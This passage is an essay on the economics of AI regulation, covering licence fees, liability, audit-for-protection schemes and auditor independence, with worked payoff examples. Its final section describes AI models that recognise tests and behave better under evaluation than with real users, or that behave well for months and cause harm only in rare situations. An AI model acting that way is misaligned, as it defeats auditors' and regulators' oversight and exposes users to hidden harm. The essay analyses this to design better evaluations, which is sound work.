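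The conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. In a November 2023 version, Guerreiro and colleagues found that approval or mandatory testing alone was insufficient, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap. Their current result also requires that a product can be withdrawn. If release is irreversible, as it is for an AI model whose weights anyone can download, a public trial has no value because nobody can act on what it reveals. The regulator must then permit or forbid release based on what it already believes.

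Overconfidence can also make refusal better for the regulator than a penalty. Suppose the reckless developer in the test example wrongly thinks that its model will pass 90% of the time. It would accept the fee of 1.8 and the penalty of 2, expecting to gain 1. The regulator would collect 3.2 from it on average but suffer 5 of harm, so its average payoff across the two developers would fall from 1 to 0.1. If the regulator instead charged 1.8 and refused permission to developers that failed, the reckless developer would deploy only 30% of the time. The regulator's average payoff would then be 1.05, partly because the reckless developer would have paid for a licence that it was unlikely to get.

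Some developers may not know whether they are the safe or unsafe type until they have built much of the system. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a regulator that doesn't know what a developer will learn or how quickly. The rule with the best guaranteed result charges a fixed amount at the start, adds no further tax on research, and sets a hard limit on how far the research may go.

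Because the developer has already paid, the charge doesn't affect its later decision to stop. The developer in the model always wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, so if it learns enough bad news to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. The hard limit is for the opposite problem, since a developer may grow slightly more confident with each month without a disaster, until it wants to continue on evidence that wouldn't convince the regulator. If the regulator is also learning, it should adjust the limit as its beliefs change.

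### An audit in exchange for less liability

Fryer's two-track menu lets a developer choose between giving a certified auditor access to its records and accepting strict liability. Suppose again that the careful developer expects to pay 1 in damages and the reckless one 5, and that an audit costs either developer 0.5. If passing the audit removed all liability and everyone passed, both would choose the audit.

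Now suppose the careful developer passes 90% of the time and the reckless one 30%, and that a developer that fails has to pay damages after all. The reckless developer still prefers the audit. It would pay 0.5 for the audit and a further 3.5 in damages on average, which is less than 5. The regulator therefore needs a penalty for failing:

| Average cost to the developer | Careful | Reckless |
|---|---|---|
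| Strict liability | 1 | 5 |
| Audit, with no penalty for failing | 0.6 | 4 |
| Audit, with a penalty of 2 for failing | 0.8 | 5.4 |

With the penalty, the careful developer chooses the audit and the reckless one accepts liability. The audit costs both the same, so the sorting depends entirely on what the auditor would find. Time spent on documents the auditor doesn't need would be waste, as would any reports that the audit track's lighter compliance rules let a developer skip without withholding useful information.

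The liability track is wasteful too. Damages are a transfer to the victims, but lawsuits are expensive. Ball (2025) reports in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that victims receive only about half of the compensation US courts award for injuries of this kind, and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. The federal scheme for vaccine injuries delivers an estimated 85% to victims. Vague liability can also discourage useful products. Fryer says he works with companies that abandoned hiring algorithms because of legal risk, even though the algorithms had produced more meritocratic results than human judgment alone. This is anecdotal, but it suggests a careful developer could have good reasons to avoid the liability track.

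Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, proposed letting developers choose private oversight in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer that wanted the protection would pick one body, meet its standards and undergo an annual audit. Other developers would remain under ordinary liability law.

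Ball argues that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and that nobody expects a telephone company to compensate the victims of a fraud committed by phone. A developer would lose the liability protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the protection would never cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. OpenAI would therefore probably still have been liable for the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own tests. Ball also considers removing the protection for the largest harms, such as incidents that do more than $500 million of damage.

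The protection is worth most to the developer whose customers are likely to do the most damage. With the numbers from Fryer's menu, if there were no penalty for failing, a reckless developer would gain 1 on average by applying for certification, and a careful one only 0.4. Ball's scheme therefore depends more on strict standards than on the right companies volunteering. If the reckless developer has to do real safety work to pass, its model becomes safer, and its bad reasons for wanting the protection matter less.

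The standards are thus a productive requirement, and the annual audit provides information about whether developers meet them. Anything else a private body demands is waste. Ball hopes that competition between these bodies will keep compliance costs down. But a body could also compete by asking fewer awkward questions, which would save developers money but make the audits less informative.

Legislators have begun trying versions of this idea. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a California bill that would have given certified developers a similar shield failed this session. Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The FRONTIER Act would instead make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. A compulsory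 audit can still uncover problems, but a regulator learns nothing from a developer agreeing to it, because the developer has no choice.

### Who chooses the auditor?

In these schemes, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. AI Frontiers argues that this gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. The problem already exists without a certification law. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or outside assessors they choose.

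Leniency matters because it brings the pass rates closer together. If a friendly auditor raised the reckless developer's pass rate from 30% to 85%, the minimum penalty needed in the original test example would rise from 1.67 to 20. The audit would take everyone just as much time but give the regulator much less information.

Ball suggests safeguards such as making auditors sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the auditing bodies' boards, and limiting how many of their staff come from the industry. He would also let the government revoke a negligent auditing body's licence, and all of its clients would then lose their protection from lawsuits. This would give a careful developer a reason to avoid a lax auditor that also certifies reckless companies.

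The threat might be less convincing in an industry with only about five frontier developers. If most of them used the same auditor, punishing one failure would expose most of the industry to lawsuits, and the government might hesitate to do that.

Hadfield and Clark's earlier work was one of the main inspirations for Ball's proposal. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they also want governments to license private regulators, but they warn against relying too heavily on industry for technical standards, because elected governments should make the value judgments involved. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would oversee.

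AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, since an insurer would lose its own money if it misjudged a developer and so has a strong reason to find out how safe its clients are. That incentive doesn't give the insurer a way to measure safety, however, and Guerreiro and colleagues point out that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from their corporate policies. The government could also collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself, which would remove the developer's choice of auditor without adding to the burden of the audit.

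Some people may distrust even an auditor that is independent of the industry. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long campaigned about the risks of AI. An auditor biased against developers would fail too many careful ones, which would also reduce the difference in pass rates. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) focuses more on the opposite bias and warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

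### Models that behave differently under test

Even an honest auditor can only report what the test measures. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Krywko (2026) writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

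A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would with real customers. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI developer could do something similar on purpose, but a model might also learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, in which case the developer could be as mistaken about the model as the auditor is.

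Suppose both developers' models recognise half of all tests and always pass those. The careful developer's pass rate rises from 90% to 95%, and the reckless one's rises from 30% to 65%. The gap between the pass rates halves, so the smallest penalty that separates the developers doubles to 3.33. If the models recognised every test, both would always pass, and even a long, expensive evaluation would be a pure burden.

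Making the evaluation look more like ordinary use might solve this problem, though making it longer wouldn't. Singh and colleagues show that a regulator can base a licence on results that build up over time, for example by continuously monitoring a service. The regulator could send some of its test requests through ordinary customer accounts, giving the model fewer clues that they were tests. The kind of limited release that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend also shows how a model behaves with real users. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example.

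Neither method is much help with a model that behaves well for months and does serious harm only in a rare situation. A limited release would probably miss this behaviour, and if it did occur during the trial, it would do real harm. For catastrophic risks, a regulator may therefore have to rely more on auditors who can examine the model and its training from the inside. Such audits take more of a developer's time and expose more of its secrets, but this burden is not wasted if they find problems that outside tests miss.
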